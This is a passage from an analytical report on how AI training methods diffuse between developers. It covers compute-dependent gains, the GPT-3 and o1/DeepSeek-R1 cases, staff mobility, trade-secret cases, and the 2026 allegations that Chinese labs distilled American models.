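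If the result is right, a published method may be of little help to a follower with few chips. On the study's figures, compute grows 4.1-fold each year, and this increases the current design's advantage over the LSTM by 63%. For a developer with a fifth of the leader's compute, that advantage would therefore be about 1.7 times smaller. The smallest developers would benefit least, since at 10¹⁶ FLOP the total gain from methods over about a decade was perhaps twentyfold, less than the gain from better hardware.

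A small developer may also be unable to tell which methods are worth adopting. Some show little benefit until they are tested at large scale, while others work in small models but fail in larger ones. A leading developer with more chips can test its ideas closer to full scale.

Scale-dependent gains also change the lag formula. If a leader stopped inventing anything but kept training larger Transformers, its methods would seem to improve every year compared with the old LSTM. A follower with the same design would get none of that improvement without more chips. To match one of the leader's models, it would need as much actual compute as the leader used, and reaching that level takes the full 12 months if R is five. If 88% of a threefold yearly gain were scale-dependent, the lag would be over 11 months instead of seven, even if methods spread instantly.

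The best Chinese developers are closer behind than that, so scale-dependent gains can't be the main source of their progress. They also train at a large scale by this study's standards. Moonshot used more than 400 times the 2023 budget to train Kimi K2.6, enough to benefit from any method in the experiments. Scale dependence is a much larger obstacle for universities and small start-ups.

### Lasting differences between developers

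If methods spread completely and immediately, two developers that train models at the same time with the same compute should get about the same results. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) tests this with data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. The study excludes reasoning models because the data do not include the compute those models use while answering.

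They estimated training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of words or word pieces in the training data. The regression is

ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The score here is the share of questions a model answers correctly, adjusted for guessing. The period term measures progress that all developers share, and the developer term measures how much better or worse one company does with the same compute. The remainder is specific to each model. Since a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.789, any other term can be converted into an equivalent multiple of compute:

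multiple = 10^(term / 0.789)

The shared gain between the first period, which ends in September 2023, and the last, which starts in July 2024, was 7.5-fold, or about 3.5-fold a year measured between the periods' midpoints. This estimate is less certain than it looks, because the whole gain had already appeared by the middle period, with no shared progress after that in the regression. Among the 122 models from ten major developers, the gain is only about 2.2-fold and statistically indistinguishable from none.

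Differences between developers were larger. The table converts a selection of the study's developer terms into multiples of compute, relative to small developers.

| Developer | Compute efficiency relative to small developers | Clearly different from small developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61× | Yes |
| Microsoft | 60× | Yes |
| 01.AI | 23× | Yes |
| OpenAI | 10× | No |
| Anthropic | 9× | No |
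| Qwen (Alibaba) | 7× | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 2× | No |

The 61-fold difference in efficiency is too large to be explained by a simple delay. If methods improve threefold a year, a developer that gets everything six months late is 1.7 times less efficient than the leader. To be 61 times less efficient, it would have to be 3.7 years late. So some developers must lack certain advantages entirely, or the measure must include something besides methods.

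Both are probably true. Mertens and colleagues count good datasets, engineering skill and the use of a larger model as a teacher as part of a company's secret sauce. Microsoft is known for small models trained largely on text generated by other models, and the calculation leaves out the compute that went into those other models. Efficiency also varies widely within companies, even though each company has all its own methods. Among the main developers' models, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, after allowing for developer and date.

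The study provides little evidence about the companies at the frontier. Its estimate for OpenAI is tenfold, but the approximate 95% interval runs from a fifth to more than 500 because the data include few OpenAI models. The study is therefore good evidence that know-how is unevenly spread across the industry, but not that OpenAI or Anthropic uses compute more efficiently than DeepSeek.

The regression also can't show how long any single advantage lasts, because it gives each developer one constant for the whole period. A company would get a high constant if it kept one method secret throughout, or if it found a new one every few months and each soon spread. Both patterns rule out instant and complete diffusion, but only the first involves a lasting secret. Even a modest lasting secret would matter. If the leader in the earlier example had a permanent twofold advantage in efficiency, the lag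 would grow by three months.

For frontier models, compute seems to matter more than any of this. Estimated training compute rose about 5,000-fold from Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, to GPT-4.5, the best in the last. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of frontier models' performance to compute. They conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without superior access to compute, but also that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume.

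The 5,000-fold figure is doubtful because it relies on an outsider's estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5, about 60 times the estimate for GPT-5. In the regression, GPT-4.5 did much worse than that much compute would predict. If its true compute was about 44 times lower, the discrepancy between it and GPT-5 would disappear, and growth in compute would explain roughly 60% of the improvement instead of more than 100%. Compute remained the largest factor when Mertens and colleagues left out the models with such estimates, so the ranking of factors is more reliable than the percentages.

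### Wider access and a higher frontier

More efficient methods let more developers reach a given capability, and they let the leading developer get more from its own chips. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) call these the access effect and the performance effect in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*.

Suppose that a leader can use 10²⁵ FLOP and a small developer 10²⁴, and that everyone's methods become three times as efficient each year. The small developer can match the leader's present model after 2.1 years even if its compute never grows, which is called the access effect. By then the leader's effective compute has also grown tenfold without extra chips, so the leader still has ten times as much effective compute as the small developer. Efficiency gains that reach everyone therefore reduce the compute needed for old capabilities without changing who has the newest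 ones.

The distinction matters most for dangerous capabilities. If a model can help a novice make a weapon once it reaches a fixed level of capability, the access effect determines how many developers can eventually build such a model. But whether a country's cyber defences are better than its rival's attacks depends on which country is ahead at the time.

Whether small developers end up close to large ones also depends on how performance is measured. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a leader that spends ever more on compute with a small developer whose budget stays fixed. Both benefit from better methods and cheaper chips, but the leader's effective compute grows faster. On any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly, the gap eventually shrinks toward zero because both approach the same ceiling. On a measure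 without a limit, the gap closes only if performance grows extremely slowly with compute, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

The gap between two developers' models can shrink on one measure while growing on another. For example, if a small developer's model makes a mistake in 1% of steps and the leader's in 0.1%, they succeed at ten-step tasks about 90% and 99% of the time. The longest task that each can complete half the time is about 69 steps for the small developer's model and 693 for the leader's. If the error rates fall to 0.1% and 0.001% some years later, the gap on ten-step tasks shrinks from nine percentage points to one, but the leader's model can now complete tasks 100 times as long as the small developer's model can, up from ten times. Fogelson and colleagues suggest that capabilities will spread widely where people need reliability on a fixed task, but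 stay concentrated where people need models to complete ever longer tasks.

The lag can also grow while the gap in scores shrinks. Suppose that the leader's compute grows fivefold a year, a small developer's fixed budget buys 1.3 times as much compute each year, and everyone's methods improve threefold a year. The leader's effective compute then grows 15-fold a year and the small developer's 3.9-fold. If they start level, the small developer needs two years to reach what the leader reaches in one, and four years to reach what the leader reaches in two. Its lag grows by about six months every year, even as their scores on an easy test become identical.

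DeepSeek and Moonshot are better placed because their compute also grows. Their lag stays constant as long as their compute keeps pace with the leader's, and it lengthens if export controls slow the growth of their compute. For a capability with a ceiling, Fogelson and colleagues expect such controls to delay a country but not stop it.

This analysis assumes that better methods reach everyone. If leaders kept some methods secret, a small developer would improve more slowly, but it would still approach the ceiling as long as some shared progress continued, though this could take a long time. Even on measures where the gap closes, it usually widens first, so a small developer may fall further behind for years before it starts to catch up.

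## How methods leave the company that found them

There is enough public evidence to show how methods reached other developers in two cases, OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020 and its o1 reasoning models from 2024. OpenAI published most of how it built GPT-3 and very little of how it built o1, yet a rival caught up with o1 sooner.

### GPT-3 and the models that followed

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. The paper gave the model's design, training procedure and settings, but OpenAI kept the weights private and let outsiders use the model only through its own service. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) traces how others reached the same level, using public sources and interviews or emails with about 30 experts.

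Over the next two years, other developers trained nine similar models that were about as capable as GPT-3 or better. Google and DeepMind built four of them, and others came from AI21 Labs in Israel, Naver in South Korea, and Baidu and Inspur in China. None of these developers made the weights widely available. DeepMind finished Gopher, which was better than GPT-3, in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI's paper, but did not announce it for another year. The first open model that Cottier counted as equally good was OPT-175B, which Meta published in May 2022, 23 months after OpenAI's paper, and gave to researchers on request.

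Both figures are probably too low. Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, so DeepMind was able to build such a model about 14 months later. He counted OPT-175B as good as GPT-3 because it scored only about 2% lower on average across 14 benchmarks, but he later accepted that it was very likely significantly worse overall.

Most of these developers made small changes to existing methods and trained their own models, an approach Cottier calls incremental research. Only Meta and EleutherAI, an independent research collective, are known to have tried to replicate GPT-3 itself. The cloud company CoreWeave gave EleutherAI free computing time, but not enough to replicate GPT-3. EleutherAI's best model used about a sixth of GPT-3's compute and performed significantly worse.

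Compute was the main obstacle for everyone outside the largest companies. Cottier estimates that GPT-3 cost $49 million in computing time, including experiments and failed attempts. OPT-175B cost about $6 million two years later, largely because newer Nvidia chips were up to six times as efficient. In a typical project of this kind, compute cost about 16 times as much as salaries. The next obstacle was finding engineers who had already trained very large models. Systems that needed less compute spread faster. Stable Diffusion, an open image generator trained with about a sixth of GPT-3's compute, came out about four months after OpenAI's rival system, DALL-E 2.

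DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers. According to Cottier, they did not realise how useful a very large language model would be, or how predictably these models improve with size, until they saw GPT-3. Public interest surged only after people began posting examples of what they had done with the model, some time after the paper came out. The table gives Cottier's estimates of how much time each kind of help saved followers, or would have saved them if they had received it.

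| Help | Follower | Time saved | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing that GPT-3 existed and worked | DeepMind and Google | 6 months | 1–18 months |
| OpenAI's published settings | EleutherAI | 1 month | 0–3 months |
| Ready-made open training code (missing) | EleutherAI | 2 months | 1–6 months |
| Ready-made open training code (missing) | Meta | 2 weeks | 1–6 weeks |
| Open training data and code to prepare it (missing) | EleutherAI | 4 weeks | 1–10 weeks |

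By these estimates, DeepMind would have needed 13 months instead of seven without the example of GPT-3. They are one researcher's judgements, and the first row is especially uncertain. Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind told Cottier that colleagues had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived in October 2019, although GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

Some companies other than the leader helped its methods spread. OpenAI did not release the software it had used to train GPT-3, but Nvidia had published Megatron-LM, a program for training very large models across many chips, in September 2019. The first model Nvidia trained with it was based on GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. Meta, AI21 Labs and EleutherAI all used Megatron-LM code, as did BigScience, an international project that released an open model called BLOOM. OpenAI's idea therefore reached weaker developers partly through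 tools that Nvidia had built around an earlier version of it.

The 23-month figure is a poor measure of how soon others could have built such a model. One reader of the study suggested that Redwood Research, a small AI safety organisation with some former OpenAI staff, could probably have built one but never tried. The reader also pointed out that Anthropic employed the people who had made GPT-3, and guessed that the company had matched the model internally by mid-2021, about six months after it was founded. If that is right, staff who changed employer took the method to a new company almost a year before Meta published its replica, and outsiders saw no sign of it.

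### o1 and DeepSeek's R1

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reported that the full o1 model solved 74% of the problems in that year's AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American school students, while the older GPT-4o solved 12%. OpenAI disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason through a long "chain of thought" before answering, and that results kept improving with more of this training and with more time to reason.

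OpenAI's announcement of o1 did not include the algorithm, the rewards or the training data. OpenAI also hid the raw chains of thought from users and showed a summary instead, citing "competitive advantage" as one of its reasons. Outside researchers had to work from a few sentences. Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* quotes the paragraph on training and tries to break down how the system works. Another interpretation at the time was that o1 had simply learned to reason better in text, without explicitly searching through alternative solutions as a chess program does. If so, it would be much easier to imitate.

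The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model on 20 November 2024, ten weeks after o1-preview. It followed with R1 on 20 January 2025, with open weights and a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), that described the training in some detail.

DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. It started from its own base model, DeepSeek-V3, and had the model write 16 answers to each question. Simple rules scored each answer for correctness, for example by comparing it with the known solution or running the code, and for the right format. An algorithm called GRPO then compared each answer with the others in its group:

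advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and score 1, and the other 12 score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to write answers with a positive advantage and less likely to write the rest. This method needs no human examples of good reasoning and no second network to estimate how promising each answer is.

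R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek began with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and then applied reinforcement learning. DeepSeek next had the model generate many answers, kept the best and combined them with other material to make about 800,000 training examples, according to the 2024 survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*. A last round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

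It is hard to say how much of R1 came from OpenAI. DeepSeek had published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, and had trained the base model itself. But it may have learned from the outputs of OpenAI's models. At a minimum, o1 provided evidence that reinforcement learning on chains of thought was worth doing at scale.

GPT-3 and o1 suggest that how much the leader discloses matters less than what the follower already has. GPT-3's imitators had a detailed paper to work from, but many of them lacked the chips. DeepSeek had little published information about o1, but it already had a strong base model and a suitable algorithm, and it later reported that R1's additional training cost only $294,000. This comparison exaggerates the effect because DeepSeek was one of the best-prepared followers in the world. Among GPT-3's followers, DeepMind is a fairer match for DeepSeek than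 Meta is, and it took seven months from OpenAI's paper, compared with 4.3 months for R1.

### Papers, code and weights in both directions

Other developers could use DeepSeek's method as soon as the paper came out, but the paper omitted details that took a capable laboratory about eight weeks to recover. In *DAPO* (March 2025), researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied plain GRPO to an open model from Alibaba's Qwen series. It scored 30% on the AIME, while DeepSeek had reported 47% for the same base model. Four changes to the procedure raised the score to 50%. One was to discard questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, because under GRPO the model learns nothing from a group of answers that all have the same score.

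The ByteDance team could do this without training a base model because Alibaba had released one. Open weights let people test new training methods at a small fraction of the usual cost. In April 2025, about 11 weeks after R1, Nvidia released Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which started from Meta's open weights and used GRPO, a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A Stanford reinforcement learning course (2026) covered GRPO and R1-Zero directly after OpenAI's o1 and o3.

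An earlier method also spread from China to the United States. Language models need a way to represent word order, and in April 2021 Jianlin Su and colleagues at the Chinese company Zhuiyi Technology published one called rotary position embeddings, which encodes each word's position as a rotation. EleutherAI, which did its research publicly, tested it the same month and used it in its own models. Google adopted it in PaLM a year later, and Meta used it in the first Llama models in 2023. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models of 2025 use it too, along with YaRN, a technique from open developers that extends the method to longer texts.

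OpenAI's use of these methods is public only because it released the weights of gpt-oss. Closed developers rarely disclose what they borrow, so American companies probably take more from Chinese and open companies than the known examples show. An American leader can read DeepSeek's papers the day they appear, while DeepSeek has to infer the leader's methods from hints. When followers publish their methods, they therefore help the leader as well as other followers, and the lead does not necessarily shrink.

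In 2022, DeepMind published an improved rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. Cottier estimates that the rule cut the compute needed to train a model like GPT-3 to about a third. If methods improve threefold a year, this one paper gave its readers about a year of progress.

Leading companies have since become less willing to publish such results. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers (recounted in Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). The best followers are now about six months behind, so some of them may have worked out the method or found a substitute by the time an embargoed paper appears.

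### Staff who change employer

Researchers who change jobs take tacit knowledge with them, including which experiments failed, and can use it immediately. California law makes such moves easy, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. Since 1872 the state has refused to enforce nearly all contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, and since 2024 this has explicitly covered contracts signed elsewhere. Courts in some other places enforce such contracts. Fortune (2025) lists strict non-compete clauses, alongside very high pay, among the ways AI companies try to keep researchers.

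Many researchers move to direct competitors. Zeki Data, a British company, tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten AI companies. Nolan reports that 25% of those who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. The AlphaFold 2 paper lists 29 authors, 13 of whom have now left DeepMind.

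People also return to companies they have left. Lilian Weng, who had worked at OpenAI, co-founded the start-up Thinking Machines and left it in the summer of 2026. Reports that she was rejoining OpenAI appeared within days, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). *Pathways to AGI* (2026), which maps the links between people and organisations in the field, finds that OpenAI has been the origin and destination of more moves than any other organisation.

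Some AI companies gain far more staff from these moves than others. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers for every one who left, while OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta 3. Anthropic's high ratio partly reflects its rapid growth, because a company that hired most of its staff recently has had few people who could leave. Google DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. The venture capital firm SignalFire found in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and almost 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. Staff mobility spreads knowledge, but it can also concentrate it, because a leading company that attracts its rivals' staff and keeps its own learns from those rivals while losing little knowledge to them.

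The wider labour market shows a similar mixture of concentration and turnover. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, used employment records to follow moves between firms from 2010 to 2022. The 10% of firms that gained the most AI staff received 56% of all such hires in 2010 and 73% in 2022. But in the United States, about 27% of the firms most central to the network of AI staff moves lost that position each year, compared with 10% in the network for other staff.

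Li and colleagues identified AI jobs by keywords, and their ten most central American firms include Walmart and General Motors, so most of the people they counted were not building frontier models. They also measured job moves, not the knowledge people took with them. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025), which uses similar records for 16,000 American firms, looks for knowledge spillovers and identifies firms with flat, lean structures as an important source. Neither study estimates how many months a new hire cuts from a frontier developer's lag. The closest thing to such an estimate is the guess that Anthropic matched GPT-3 within six months, which concerns a whole founding team rather than a single hire.

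Moves between American companies can't directly explain how Chinese developers keep up. Some senior researchers have left American companies for Chinese ones, including Wu Yonghui, who went from Google to ByteDance in 2025, but the data on researchers' moves between leading laboratories mostly cover Western companies.

Secrecy may lead staff to leave. DeepMind began to lose more people at about the time it tightened its publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made it less attractive to scientists. The rules were at most one cause, since current and former employees also mentioned rivals' pay, low morale and frustration over Google's position in the AI race. Still, a company that stops publishing may spread the same knowledge through employees who leave.

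### Talk, leaks and theft

Informal talk leaves few records, so its effect is hard to measure. Cottier suspects that information about unreleased models sometimes passes between people at different laboratories. In one case such information reached the press in February 2020, when a journalist described an OpenAI project to train a system on images and text. The project seems to have been DALL-E or work that led to it, and OpenAI announced DALL-E 11 months later. Informal talk usually reveals the direction of a project rather than a working recipe, but the direction may be the valuable part for a well-equipped rival.

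Methods can also spread through job interviews, and an American court recently considered how far those interviews can go. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, claiming that former employees had taken source code and other secrets with them. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the case in February 2026. The second version centred on Xuechen Li, an engineer who gave a presentation about his work while OpenAI was recruiting him. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Suffers Second Court Blow In A Month*, xAI alleged that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and wanted what Li knew.

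Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* reports that Lin dismissed this version too, on 15 June 2026, and barred xAI from filing the claim again. She found no evidence that OpenAI had induced Li to reveal secrets and held that asking candidates about past work is routine in hiring. OpenAI has stated that Li never worked there and that it obtained no secrets from xAI. Under the ruling, companies can still ask recruits about their experience in general terms, and much tacit knowledge passes this way.

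The main criminal case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google who began uploading confidential documents to a personal account in May 2022. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he took more than 1,000 files about Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. He later founded a company in China. A document he circulated in November 2023 mentioned Google's computing platform and included the claim that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

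A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison for the remaining counts. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

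There is no public sign that anyone built a working system from Ding's files, either in the 18 months after he began copying them or since. The files described how to build and run a large computing cluster, not how to train a better model.

Apple's July 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI has even less to do with AI methods. Apple accuses OpenAI and two former Apple engineers of taking secrets about consumer hardware, according to Mondaq's *Apple, OpenAI, And High-Tech Poaching*. In August, Apple claimed that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. These remain allegations, and OpenAI has denied any interest in other companies' trade secrets.

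Leaks can be much faster than the other routes. In February 2023 Meta announced its first Llama models and offered the weights only to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted them on the internet forum 4chan, where anyone could download them. Meta had already published a paper on Llama's design and training, so the leak did more to widen access to a capable model than to spread methods.

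### Which channels matter most

The relative importance of these channels depends on the follower. For a company that already has chips, engineers and a good base model, the most valuable thing a leader provides is probably the demonstration that a method works. Cottier estimates its value at six months, several times that of published settings or code, and DeepSeek's quick response to o1 fits this estimate. For American companies, staff moves probably rank second and may rank first, because a new colleague can supply both the direction and the practical details. Papers matter more to Chinese developers, who hire fewer people from the frontier laboratories.

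Open weights are by far the most useful kind of release for universities, start-ups and others with little compute, because they provide in a day a model these developers could not build themselves. Published code and training details are the next most useful, since they save a small team months and a large one only weeks. A demonstration alone is of little use to a developer without the resources to repeat it.

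Theft ranks last among the documented ways AI methods leave a company, but its rank is the least reliable because successful thieves have reason to hide what they did. The known cases are thefts that failed or that someone noticed.

Companies can stop publishing papers and weights, and several already publish less. Keeping staff from leaving is harder, at least in California. Hiding what a model can do is harder still for a company that wants to sell it, because rivals see the results when customers do. A developer could use its best model only internally, although the early report about OpenAI's image project suggests that news of it may still leak.

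## Training on a rival model's outputs

A company that sells access to its model also supplies rivals with training material, because they can train less capable models on its answers. In this process, called distillation, the model that learns is the student and the model that wrote the answers is the teacher. American companies and agencies accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models on a very large scale. If Chinese progress depends on distillation, Chinese companies could stay a few months behind indefinitely without being able to take the lead.

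### From queries to a trained model

The follower starts by collecting or generating a large set of tasks, such as programming problems. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, including any reasoning the teacher shows. It then discards bad answers, for example by running the code, and trains the student to reproduce the good ones. For each answer, training reduces

loss = −Σ ln P(teacher's next word, given the question and the answer so far)

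Here P is the probability the student assigned to the word the teacher wrote. A word assigned a probability of 10% adds 2.3 to the loss, and one assigned 90% adds 0.1.

Training on a rival model's outputs can take very little data. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, describes a November 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model, which gave them 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to train a 72-billion-parameter Alibaba model, two months after OpenAI released o1-preview.

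Distillation takes little compute because the student doesn't have to find the solutions itself. Reinforcement learning works only if some of the model's own attempts succeed. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 answers, the number DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, contains a correct one only 1.6% of the time, and the model learns nothing from the other groups. In distillation, a single good answer from the teacher gives the student a complete solution to learn from.

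A teacher model can also supply grades or tasks for reinforcement learning that the follower runs itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) claims that DeepSeek had Anthropic's model Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, so that the grades could serve as rewards. It also describes developers using Claude to generate tens of thousands of reinforcement learning tasks.

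The teacher's outputs don't reveal its design, its training data or the experiments that failed, but the follower can train a model without them. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) trained a small model with a specialist mathematics model as its teacher, once on the problems used to train the teacher and once on an unrelated set. The results were about equally good.

Few earlier technologies could be copied this way. Access to foreign jet engines, for example, did little to help China build its own. Rivals can train an imitation on an AI model's outputs, and the owner can't sell access to the model without supplying some of those outputs. Seeds are perhaps the closest parallel, since a farmer can grow a new crop from part of the last one without knowing how the breeder developed the variety. But many seeds produce nearly the same plant again, while a model trained on another's outputs only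 approximates it.

### What a student learns and what it misses

A model trained on another model's outputs learns far more from written-out reasoning than from final answers. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on solutions from commercial models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

| Training material | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|
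| None | 1% | 1% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3% | 11% |
| Solutions from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 52% | 12% |
| Solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | 16% |
| Solutions from GPT-5.4 mini | 55% | 15% |

The gain of about 50 points on the easier test may partly reflect the student model learning to write out steps it may already have been able to follow. On the harder test, training on the solutions added at most five points compared with training on final answers alone. Summaries of the reasoning also helped, though less than the full reasoning. Companies that hide the raw reasoning and show a summary, as OpenAI did with o1, therefore probably slow imitators without stopping them.

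When it developed R1, DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning by training two copies of an open Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters. The copy trained on R1's outputs scored 73% on the AIME, while the copy trained by reinforcement learning scored 47%. ByteDance's later version of the reinforcement-learning copy scored 50%. Distillation was clearly the better method for a small model with a good teacher available. However, someone first had to train R1, and DeepSeek concluded that progress beyond the frontier might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

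Results are more mixed when a test differs from the training material. In *Interaction Scaling* (2026), a student model trained on 37 of its teacher's solutions completed about 10 of 44 unfamiliar tasks, while the teacher completed 20. The student did best when its reasoning was limited to 1,500 characters. On a separate set of 18 hard tasks, it succeeded 44% of the time with that limit and 17% with twice the length. A small student may therefore be unable to use all the reasoning a large teacher provides.

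Skills learned in one subject carry over to some tasks but not others. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained a student model on mathematics alone. The model's score on the science test GPQA-Diamond rose from 39% to 54%, but its score on a test of following instructions fell slightly, from 26.3% to 25.9%. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* found that mathematical skill carried over to another language and to longer problems, but did not guarantee equal improvement in other fields.

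The breadth of the training material seems to explain much of this. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026), a student model trained only on school mathematics did worse on other tests than before training, even with a much stronger teacher. Adding 10% broader material improved the student's results on all five tests. The student also matched its teacher on the AIME when each had eight attempts at every problem.

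The same study gives some reason to doubt that reinforcement learning always generalises better than imitation. A specialist teacher produced by narrow reinforcement learning lost more of its ability on other tests than its student did. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) examined distillation in the first stage of training and found larger gains on unfamiliar text (up to 8.9%) than on familiar text (up to 4.3%).

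Several of these studies use on-policy distillation, in which the student model writes an answer and the teacher model supplies probabilities for each word. Sellers of closed models rarely provide those probabilities in full, so a rival usually has only the text. The students are also far smaller than Moonshot's. With those reservations, the research suggests that a follower can acquire a wide range of skills by collecting a wide range of outputs, but may do badly on whatever it leaves out. This could partly explain why open models trail closed ones by more on private benchmarks than on public ones, although training aimed at the public tests would have the same effect.

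### The allegations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of its terms of service. Anthropic published much higher figures for two of the companies in September, according to 金融界's *偷把用户请求转接Claude？* (2026), a Chinese news report.

| Developer | Exchanges claimed in February | Exchanges claimed in September |
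|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No comparable figure |

Anthropic attributes the traffic to these companies from its own technical records, which outsiders mostly can't check. It also has an interest in the matter, because it competes with all three and supports tighter export controls on chips. Still, the details are fairly specific. The companies mostly asked for reasoning, coding and the use of software tools, which Anthropic considers Claude's most distinctive strengths. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

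If the figures are right, they are large enough to matter. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples in one stage of training R1, and Moonshot's 23 million exchanges are almost 30 times as many. But the two counts aren't directly comparable, because a developer may discard most of the exchanges it collects, and some of the traffic may have had another purpose. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* reports the allegation that Moonshot sent nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Anthropic's models and passed off the answers as its own. Anthropic believes that Moonshot then trained on the answers, but a company short of chips might also route requests this way just to keep its service running.

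OpenAI has made similar accusations. According to Dear Hueman, it sent a memo about DeepSeek to members of the US House of Representatives in February 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic accuses Deepseek, Moonshot and MiniMax of stealing Claude's AI data* reports that Google has also described similar attempts by Chinese laboratories.

The American government made a stronger claim than the companies did. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It describes distillation as the core of the development strategies of DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, "not merely a supplement" to them. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but the inference is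 weak because the number of queries a company sends does not show how much its models improved.

The warning lists models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. One of them is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, after that period ended and almost seven months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the list as published can't be entirely right. Their objection to DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million is more convincing, because that figure leaves out the cost of obtaining data from other models.

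The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported on the February claims. In September Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not respond to a request made outside business hours. China's Commerce Ministry said there was "no factual or legal basis" for accusations of industrial-scale distillation. The Straits Times reports that in private talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and offered to act where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

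Distillation is a standard technique, and Anthropic distils its own models into smaller ones. The legal and commercial dispute is about permission to train on a rival's outputs, but only how much the followers gained matters for how fast AI methods spread.

### How much of Kimi K3 came from Claude

The main test case is Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. It scored within three points of Claude Fable 5, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Within a week Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, claimed that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 to develop K3. The agencies' September warning repeats the claim and calls the amount of Fable 5 data "significant", without giving a share.

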